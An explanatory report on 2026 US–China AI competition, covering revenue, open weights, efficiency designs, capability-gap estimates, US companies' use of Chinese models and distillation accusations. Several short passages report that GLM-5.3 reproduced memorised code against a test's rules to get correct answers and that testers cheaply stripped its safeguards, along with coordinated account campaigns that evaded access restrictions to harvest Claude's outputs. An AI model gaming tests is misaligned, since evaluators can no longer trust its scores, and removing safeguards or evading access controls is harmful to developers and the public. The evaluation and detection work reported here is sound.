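# Competition Between American and Chinese AI Developers, and What Consolidation and Separation Do to Innovation

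## Who the competitors are and how the rivalry began

Nearly all of the companies that build the most capable AI models are American or Chinese. Three American firms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell the strongest models. Chinese developers are some months behind, with models that cost less, many of which anyone can download. The companies compete for customers under rules that each government writes with the other country in mind. Since 2022 the American government has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and in October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its own export controls on AI technology.

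### How companies make and sell a model

A large language model, the kind of AI used in chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and software that does arithmetic on them. The weights determine how the model responds to what a user types. Training sets the weights. A computer runs text through the model, measures how far the model's predictions are from the text that follows, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. A company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day is called a frontier lab.

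Running the finished model, called inference, takes far less work per request than training, but that work is repeated for every question. Both training and inference use compute, meaning processing power. Researchers measure the total used in training in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A company can have enough compute to train a model but not enough to serve it to users. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

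A developer can keep a model closed or publish its weights. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's own service or a licensed cloud. Individuals mostly use an app. Businesses mostly use an API, the interface through which their software sends requests to the model and receives its outputs, and they pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a public library of models (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model outside the developer's app or API and adapt it to new uses. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* treats this freedom as the defining feature of open-weight models. The developer can revoke a customer's access to an API, but not to weights the customer has already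 downloaded.

People often use the term "open source" loosely for these models. A fully open-source release would include the training data and code as well as the weights, but most models described as open are only open-weight, according to *Two Loops* (2026) from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), from the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, draws the same distinction.

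### The American labs

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and earns its money from subscriptions and API sales. About 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users were paying in 2025, and running the model for the rest cost OpenAI $3.9 billion a year. Zhang (张) cites these figures from The Information in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese article on AI companies' income. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and sells mainly to businesses. According to The Decoder, it has overtaken OpenAI in revenue, largely because of its coding tools. Both companies keep their leading models closed, though OpenAI has published a few smaller ones. Both also pay part of their income to large cloud companies. Anthropic pays Amazon and Google, and OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% through 2030.

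Google, by contrast, does not need its models to pay for themselves because it earns its money from advertising and cloud computing. It puts its closed Gemini models into products that people already use and also publishes a family of smaller open-weight models, Gemma. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also earns its money from advertising. Its Llama models were the best-known open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. According to *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the investor Wing VC, they have since dropped below 1% of the traffic passing through services that route requests among many models, a measure that leaves out the big consumer apps. Elon Musk's xAI, which now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX, sells subscriptions and API access to its Grok models and has published the weights of some older versions. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's sales were running below $1 billion a year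 before SpaceX bought it.

### The Chinese developers

The research group Epoch AI studied job postings at six companies it chose as the most notable Chinese AI companies: ByteDance, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, are large companies with other businesses. The other four are young firms that do little besides AI. Z.ai (still called Zhipu, its older name, in much of the coverage) and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its early research. DeepSeek is now preparing to list in Shanghai.

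The revenue figures below are annualised, meaning that they project a company's recent sales, such as those of the last month, over a year. They come from Zhang's account of an October 2026 report by Epoch AI and from estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group, which appear in China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). The two sets of figures differ only for DeepSeek.

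| Developer | Annualised revenue, September 2026 | Main sources of income | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | about $4 billion | Cloud access to its models; advertising on its video apps | Sells its main Doubao models as a closed service |
| Alibaba | about $2.4 billion | Cloud computing, including access to its models | Many Qwen models as open weights; some of the largest stay closed |
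| Z.ai | about $1.8 billion | API access and coding subscriptions | GLM text models as open weights; some image-reading models stay closed |
| Moonshot AI | about $1 billion | Subscriptions, API access, the beginnings of licence fees | Kimi models as open weights, with conditions on large sellers |
| MiniMax | about $0.8 billion | Video and companion apps; API access | Text models as open weights; video models stay closed |
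| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion to $1 billion | API access | Its main models as open weights |

Anthropic's figure for the same month was about $65 billion and OpenAI's about $40 billion, so the six Chinese companies together earned roughly a tenth of what those two did. *Leading AI companies*, from Epoch AI, gives the same proportion. It is only approximate, partly because the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba cover mainly sales of model access and leave out much of what AI adds to their other businesses. On the American side, Epoch AI warns that Anthropic counts the full price of what customers buy through cloud platforms while OpenAI counts only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

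Part of the gap comes from publishing weights, which lets other companies sell the model. Zhang gives the example of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai released the weights and put the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, at half price. A day later, 12 other companies were selling it. By 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Overall use of the model rose 17% in those weeks, but Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on the marketplace fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek collects an estimated 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek models.

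The giants can tolerate this more easily. Alibaba rents out computers, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that a thriving supply of open models brings in more cloud customers. ByteDance's video generator has made short online dramas very cheap to produce, and the producers then advertise on Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, to find an audience.

The smaller companies have to look harder for revenue. Z.ai used to earn most of its revenue by installing custom systems for government agencies, state firms and banks. Delivery and maintenance costs did not fall as the business grew, so that work's share of revenue dropped from 73.7% in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026. Moonshot has tried changing its licence. The licence for its 2025 model, K2, only required very large commercial users to display the model's name. The K3 licence requires companies that sell access to the model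 and have revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate commercial agreement. Moonshot has reportedly sought up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 on their clouds. It is unclear whether Moonshot can enforce the licence, because American copyright law generally requires a human author and an automated process produces the model's weights.

### A short chronology

- 7 October 2022. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. ChatGPT appeared the next month, and some experts then put the American lead at three years or more, as Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls.
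- January 2025. DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. The company's claimed training cost of about $6 million, which Fortune (2026) called pocket change beside American budgets, left out earlier research and experiments.
- June 2026. Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers on the 13th and published the weights on the 16th, by the dates in Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. One day before the first of those dates, the US government had restricted access to Anthropic's two strongest models, a coincidence that the newsletter article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* picked out as making open weights more attractive.
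- July 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the 16th and published its 2.8 trillion parameters on the 27th, which by the company's account, in Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, made it the first open model of its size. Estimates of the American lead that month ran from weeks to nine months.
- 16 October 2026. China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, and a duty to register certain transfers abroad took effect the same day, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within ten days DeepSeek and MiniMax had clearance to carry on overseas, as Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported.
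- 19 November 2026. An American rule came into force on data centres outside China that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, places it in a line of chip controls that the Commerce Department has extended "in fits and starts" since 2022.

The rivalry is only partly between the two countries, because Chinese developers also compete with one another. Z.ai's shares had risen more than 1,100% by mid-July 2026. They then fell 40% in two days when another Chinese start-up released Kimi K3, Fortune (2026) reported.

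### Three questions that people run together

Competition, consolidation and separation are different things, though it is easy to combine them into one story in which companies compete harder and stop helping one another, a few large companies absorb the rest, and the world splits into two AI industries.

One question is whether rivalry makes firms less cooperative. Competing labs can still warn each other about an attack, share what they learn about a dangerous capability or agree on common tests. A lab may stop cooperating if it fears losing its lead, but labs may also cooperate more when they face the same outside threat.

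Another issue is market structure, and whether fewer firms means less innovation. Economists use the term "consolidation" when an industry's firms, staff or key inputs pass into fewer hands. This can happen entirely within one country and without changing how the remaining firms treat each other.

The last topic is decoupling, the deliberate reduction of trade, investment and research ties between two economies. How much it costs and how long it will last are separate questions.

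Events in 2026 show these things moving independently. In September the American and Chinese governments set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI, and in October Beijing proposed its export controls. Cooperation on safety and separation in trade grew within weeks of each other, so a measure of one would have been a poor guide to the other. (These were governments, of course, and companies may behave differently.)

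Separation between the American and Chinese AI industries does not determine how concentrated each market becomes. China's field is getting more crowded, and Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, compares the latest entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all deciding to build language models from scratch. Among American and other leading AI start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of the revenue, according to The Decoder. Both markets developed under the same chip controls. A barrier can protect newcomers from foreign competition, but it can also limit their access to chips and customers, and we need evidence about firms to know which effect is larger. Even if rivalry were found to produce better models, that would not show whether the labs share their safety research.

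"Separation" covers several kinds of ties, and some of them remain. Four years into the chip controls, Epoch AI found Chinese developers still advertising for engineers to work with Nvidia's American-designed chips, and in October 2026 Amazon began selling access to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on its cloud, sharing the revenue with Z.ai. The cost of a control is a weak predictor of how long it will last, because a government may keep an expensive one for security and drop another when its allies object. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. By May, amid protests from American industry and allied governments, the Trump administration had said it would not enforce the rule. It did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, in the same document that tightened the controls on China.

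## How Chinese developers compete with less computing power

Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals, partly because the chip controls keep Nvidia's best processors from them. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House figure that puts the American share of the world's compute at 74%. To compete, Chinese developers design models that need less computation, charge low prices and publish the models' weights.

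### Designs that save arithmetic

In a conventional model, which engineers call dense, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits much of the network into blocks called experts. For each token, a small component called the router scores the experts and passes the token to the few with the highest scores. The rest do nothing until a token comes their way. (The experts rarely match human subjects such as law or chemistry. The division of labour emerges during training.) The parameters that work on a given token are its active parameters, and they largely determine how much arithmetic the model needs. The standard estimate is:

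training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the computer works out how to adjust the weights.

DeepSeek-V3 is a model of December 2024, so it is old by now, but DeepSeek published the numbers that the estimate needs. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

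6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If all 671 billion parameters were active, the total would be:

6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is about 18 times the first, but this ratio overstates the saving because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably perform better than DeepSeek-V3. A fairer comparison is with a dense model of equal quality, which would have between 37 billion and 671 billion parameters.

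The same reduction in computation applies each time someone uses the model. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so DeepSeek-V3 needs about 74 billion operations per token, while the dense version would need 1.3 trillion. The design doesn't save memory, because the router may select any expert and the whole model therefore has to stay loaded.

Developers therefore also store each parameter in fewer bits. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits each. At 16 bits each, they would take up 5.6 terabytes. Z.ai appears to serve GLM-5.2 at eight bits per parameter. The model has 744 billion parameters, according to Sivesind's *Alert* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran the eight-bit version for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests,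 so the compression seems to reduce performance little.

A third approach reduces the computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples this work. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs found ways to cut the complexity by an order of magnitude by concentrating on the most relevant tokens. In a hypothetical 100,000-token document, a token at the end would normally need 100,000 comparisons. A model that first selects 2,000 relevant tokens makes 50 times fewer, though the selection also takes some computation.

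Developers can also improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. Z.ai built GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026, on the same base as June's GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to post-training, which is further training on chosen tasks after the main run.

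Burke attributes this to scarcity. In Burke's account, American labs initially made up for inefficient methods by buying more computing power, while Chinese labs could not, so they looked for more efficient methods. But American labs can use the same methods. Google researchers described the modern mixture-of-experts layer in 2017, and a lab with more chips can apply any published efficiency technique to a larger model. Efficient design makes the chip shortage less damaging but does not remove it. Another proposed explanation for Chinese progress is training on American models' outputs, which American agencies accuse six Chinese developers of doing.

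### How large the gap is

Estimates of the American lead in 2026 run from a few weeks to about a year. Much of the spread comes from people measuring different things.

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), measures how many months Chinese models lag behind American ones. It tests models on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, then uses a statistical method called item response theory to estimate task difficulty and model ability together. Each 400-point increase on the resulting scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has an even chance, a model 400 points higher should succeed ten times out of 11. CAISI then finds an American model with a similar score and compares release dates. By this method, GLM-5.2, whose weights were released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of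 six months. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April, was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses a similar statistical approach to combine results from many benchmarks. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. That average covers the past three years and is a poor guide to any one model of late 2026.

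Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines the results of several tests into an index score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on this index on 26 October 2026, three points behind the best American model, according to the Korean news report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (Park [박], 2026). A gap in points does not correspond to a fixed number of months of development, and the release of one new American model can widen it overnight.

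Other analysts use percentages, which tend to make the gap look small. Bloomberg Intelligence found Chinese models 6% behind American ones in June, compared with 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 show how much these percentages depend on the choice of test. The right-hand column gives the best score from three American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

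| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public code | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| CTF-Archive | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4% | 57.2% |
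| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |

All the models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can show almost no gap between them. The widest gap is on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, so developers cannot have trained on its problems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

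Familiarity with test material is a problem for GLM-5.3 too. The security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which broke the test's rules but let it reach correct answers, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Public test scores probably overstate its abilities, and may well overstate those of other models, including American ones.

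The better-designed measurements are consistent with a lag of four to eight months. Later tests did not support the much shorter estimates from July, which Chow linked to new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The lag may grow again. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in late November that it could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

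### Why the gap differs by task

Chinese models' advances in hacking have alarmed Washington most. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The two chairmen wrote that these models no longer stay "safely six months behind the American frontier" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their main example was GLM-5.3. An American developer had found that the model could build complete attacks on software flaws at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

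That American developer was Anthropic, which reported its findings in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the case for closed models, but CAISI reached a similar conclusion in a separate assessment. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks and estimated the lag at around four months.

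A four-month lag is shorter than a six-month one, but Mythos Preview was no longer new. GLM-5.3 was further behind on longer operations. AsiaOne reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

The gap in hacking ability varies by skill. In June, GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws, according to Sivesind, but CAISI scored it far lower at turning flaws into attacks. It is also unclear what counts as finding a flaw. noze points out that in the paper behind CyberGym, a popular benchmark, 759 program crashes yielded only nine confirmed new vulnerabilities after people checked them by hand.

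What a developer chooses to work on also matters. Z.ai describes GLM-5.3 as a coding model with "emergent cyber capabilities", and it ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Writing code and attacking it require much of the same knowledge. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.3, but Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American cyber evaluation in July, where the top American models averaged 76.2%. CAISI still ranked K3 above GLM-5.2, but by September it had ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models.

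Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar unevenness in its own tests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, GLM-5.2 matches an American model from four months earlier on narrow cyber tasks and one from seven months earlier on another set of tasks. AISI estimated the earlier gap at six to ten months.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

The House committees opened their investigation in April 2026 with letters to the home-rental company Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added the food-delivery company DoorDash in July. Over seven months they gathered documents, written answers, internal evaluation records and briefings from the three companies, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, AI developers and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*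 (2026), they also wanted to know whether American companies had to choose between expensive or closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

Three companies cannot show how common the practice is, and the committees themselves described the cases as "illustrative, not exhaustive", as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes. The cases are detailed, however:

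- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One drives an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash's engineers had tried models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had put 25 Chinese model families into use, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.
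- Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model that it sells under its own name, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base.

Anysphere's case resembles others. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) wrote that prominent American developers launched a series of products built on Chinese open models in mid-2026, while American labs were accusing Chinese ones of copying.

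The committees found that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. They also found a lack of American alternatives. The best American open-weight model was tenth in the latest ranking they looked at, behind six Chinese ones.

Chinese models are much cheaper than American ones, though the gap varies with the comparison. The Washington think tank CNAS found Chinese models selling for as little as one-seventeenth of the price of American equivalents, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese translation of the CNAS report. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost. Suppose a company uses an American model for all its engineering tasks, and each task costs the same. Moving 75%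 of them to a Chinese model would cut its bill to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 40% of what it was. The saving would be smaller in practice, since the hard tasks that stay with the American model usually cost more.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing for the models they used, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Sales figures therefore miss this kind of use. The congressional committees looked at downloads instead, and found that Chinese models made up 41% of those from the leading public library of open models over the previous year. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, because Airbnb can serve millions of customers from one copy and a hobbyist may download a dozen models without using any.

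The committees' other findings concern risk. Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the chance that user data goes to China, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. Independent researchers had found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, according to Bot Mutiny. GLM-5.3's safeguards were also easy to remove. Testers cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% at an estimated cost of $4,400. This second risk has little to do with whether American companies such as Airbnb or DoorDash use Chinese models, because an attacker can download GLM-5.3 even if they all avoid it.

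### What a developer gains from publishing weights

The shortage of chips strengthens one of several reasons for Chinese developers to publish their models' weights, which is that other companies can then serve customers the developers have no capacity for. Developers lose income by publishing, since others can sell the same model. Within three weeks, 26 companies were reselling Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash. But Moonshot had to turn away Kimi K3 subscribers in July for lack of capacity. Once it published the weights, American cloud companies with chips that Moonshot cannot buy could serve the model as well. Moonshot gives up most of the income from those companies' customers, but it could not have served them all itself.

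Publishing model weights also lets developers reach buyers who would never send their data to a Chinese company's API. Airbnb can run Qwen on American machines without a contract with Alibaba. Engineers who know a model may later pay for the developer's service or recommend the model's next version. A model that ranks well also attracts investors and staff.

Developers need funding to cover their losses in the meantime. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee name state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute as sources of support. Private money also comes from companies' other businesses and the stock market. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. The July valuation was about 600 times the previous year's sales,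 so investors must have expected Z.ai to charge much higher prices or gain many more paying customers.

Some developers have started to charge for open models. Moonshot's K3 licence requires large resellers, which take customers from Moonshot, to sign a commercial agreement. The clause is not aimed at companies that use an open model inside their own business, as Airbnb does with Qwen. Z.ai, by contrast, published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell the work.

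### A state plan or a business plan

The committees see the low prices and free weights as a state strategy to make the world depend on Chinese technology. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They see the new licences as the start of a second phase, in which dependent customers begin to pay. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, agrees. He says China has less to offer at the frontier and so uses state policy and capital to kill competition in cheap open models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

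The commercial explanation is that young companies with few chips and many rivals give their product away to win users, then charge the biggest ones. Software companies everywhere do this. Chinese state media go further and treat the American concern as a pretext. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) quotes experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

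Rising licence fees are consistent with both readings, so the Chinese companies' behaviour towards one another is better evidence. CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek took that place in the spring, and Z.ai overtook it in June. These companies undercut one another and lose sales to resellers of their own models, which is difficult to reconcile with a single plan to lock customers in. But Beijing can benefit from a price war without directing it. It can subsidise compute and encourage open release because it wants foreign users, while the companies publish their models for their own reasons. The evidence that the state encouraged a strategy that already made business sense is stronger than the evidence that it centrally directed prices and licences.

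Dependence also requires that customers find it hard to leave. DoorDash told the committees that it could need up to six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but that it could switch most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. It was answering a hostile inquiry, so it had reason to make leaving sound easy. But DoorDash has 25 model families in service and is evidently used to swapping them.

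The committees' comparison with Huawei, whose network equipment Congress paid billions to remove, fits DoorDash's one embedded system better than the rest. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. That would give it some leverage over customers who need the next version, but none over weights they have already downloaded.

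## Training on a rival's outputs

Another explanation, offered by American labs and officials, is that Chinese developers keep up with fewer chips by training their models on the outputs of American ones. This practice, called distillation, is common throughout the industry. The evidence that Chinese developers have done it in violation of the American companies' terms is strong, but the evidence about how much they gained is much weaker.

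### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. A developer distils a model in four steps:

1. It writes prompts that exercise the skill it wants, such as thousands of programming tasks.
2. It sends the prompts to the teacher and stores the replies.
3. It filters the replies and throws out those that are wrong, garbled or repetitive. Code is easy to filter, because the developer can run each program and keep the ones that work.
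4. It trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompt and reply. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to answer similar prompts as the teacher did.

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. They trained a "student" model on the probability that a "teacher" model gave to each possible answer. Customers of a closed language model usually see only the finished text, which carries less information than these probabilities. Today distillation mostly means using one model to generate training data for another, as Toner (2026) explained in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

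Many leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. Distillers want this reasoning more than the answer because it contains the intermediate steps. Anthropic trained a student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and it scored 80.4% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article on the company's defences against distillation.

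A developer can also use the teacher model to score the student model's answers. It then uses those scores to train the student by reinforcement learning, which makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The student model learns some of the teacher's skills, but its developer never obtains the teacher's weights. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot be used to steal a whole model. It lets a developer speed up or skip parts of the work, but the developer still needs its own design, engineers and compute.

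### When distillation becomes adversarial

AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics distil commercial models for research, and the companies largely accept this. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, wrote in July 2026 that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

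The Frontier Model Forum's industry guide, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which is done without permission. The leading American labs forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, so a company that does this breaks a contract. Toner added that recreating a competitor's training data could potentially count as taking trade secrets by improper means, but the breach of contract is much clearer.

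A single request rarely shows whether the sender is distilling the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Anyone might send such a prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. Much of the evidence against Chinese developers consists of such patterns.

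### What the accusers could see

In February 2026, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek had used unauthorised distillation to improve its models, according to Semafor's *US firms accused Chinese rivals of training their AIs using American models* (2026). Just Security recounts that OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI could observe the requests that reached its servers, but not what DeepSeek did with the replies. Google also reported a case that month, involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

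Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February. It attributed over 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted | How Anthropic traced the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Request data led to specific researchers |
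| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, computer vision | Request data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, using software tools | Request data and infrastructure; timing matched MiniMax's product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary business customer would have little reason to switch so much work so quickly, so the timing supports Anthropic's view that MiniMax was collecting Claude's outputs for training.

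Toner testified on 22 April, relying on public information and without access to either side's records. She found strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they are so close behind. She also asked the FBI and the intelligence agencies to find out whether the Chinese companies coordinate with one another or get help from their government.

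The accusations grew over the summer. In June, Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, all made within about six weeks, to operators linked to Alibaba. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model. By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report.

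That month the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese developers. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up. The agencies concluded that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also called distillation the "core" of the companies' AI strategy, a much stronger conclusion than Anthropic's or Toner's.

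The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can go to great lengths to get something useful without depending on it. Some of the advisory's details are also hard to reconcile. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the period they gave. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

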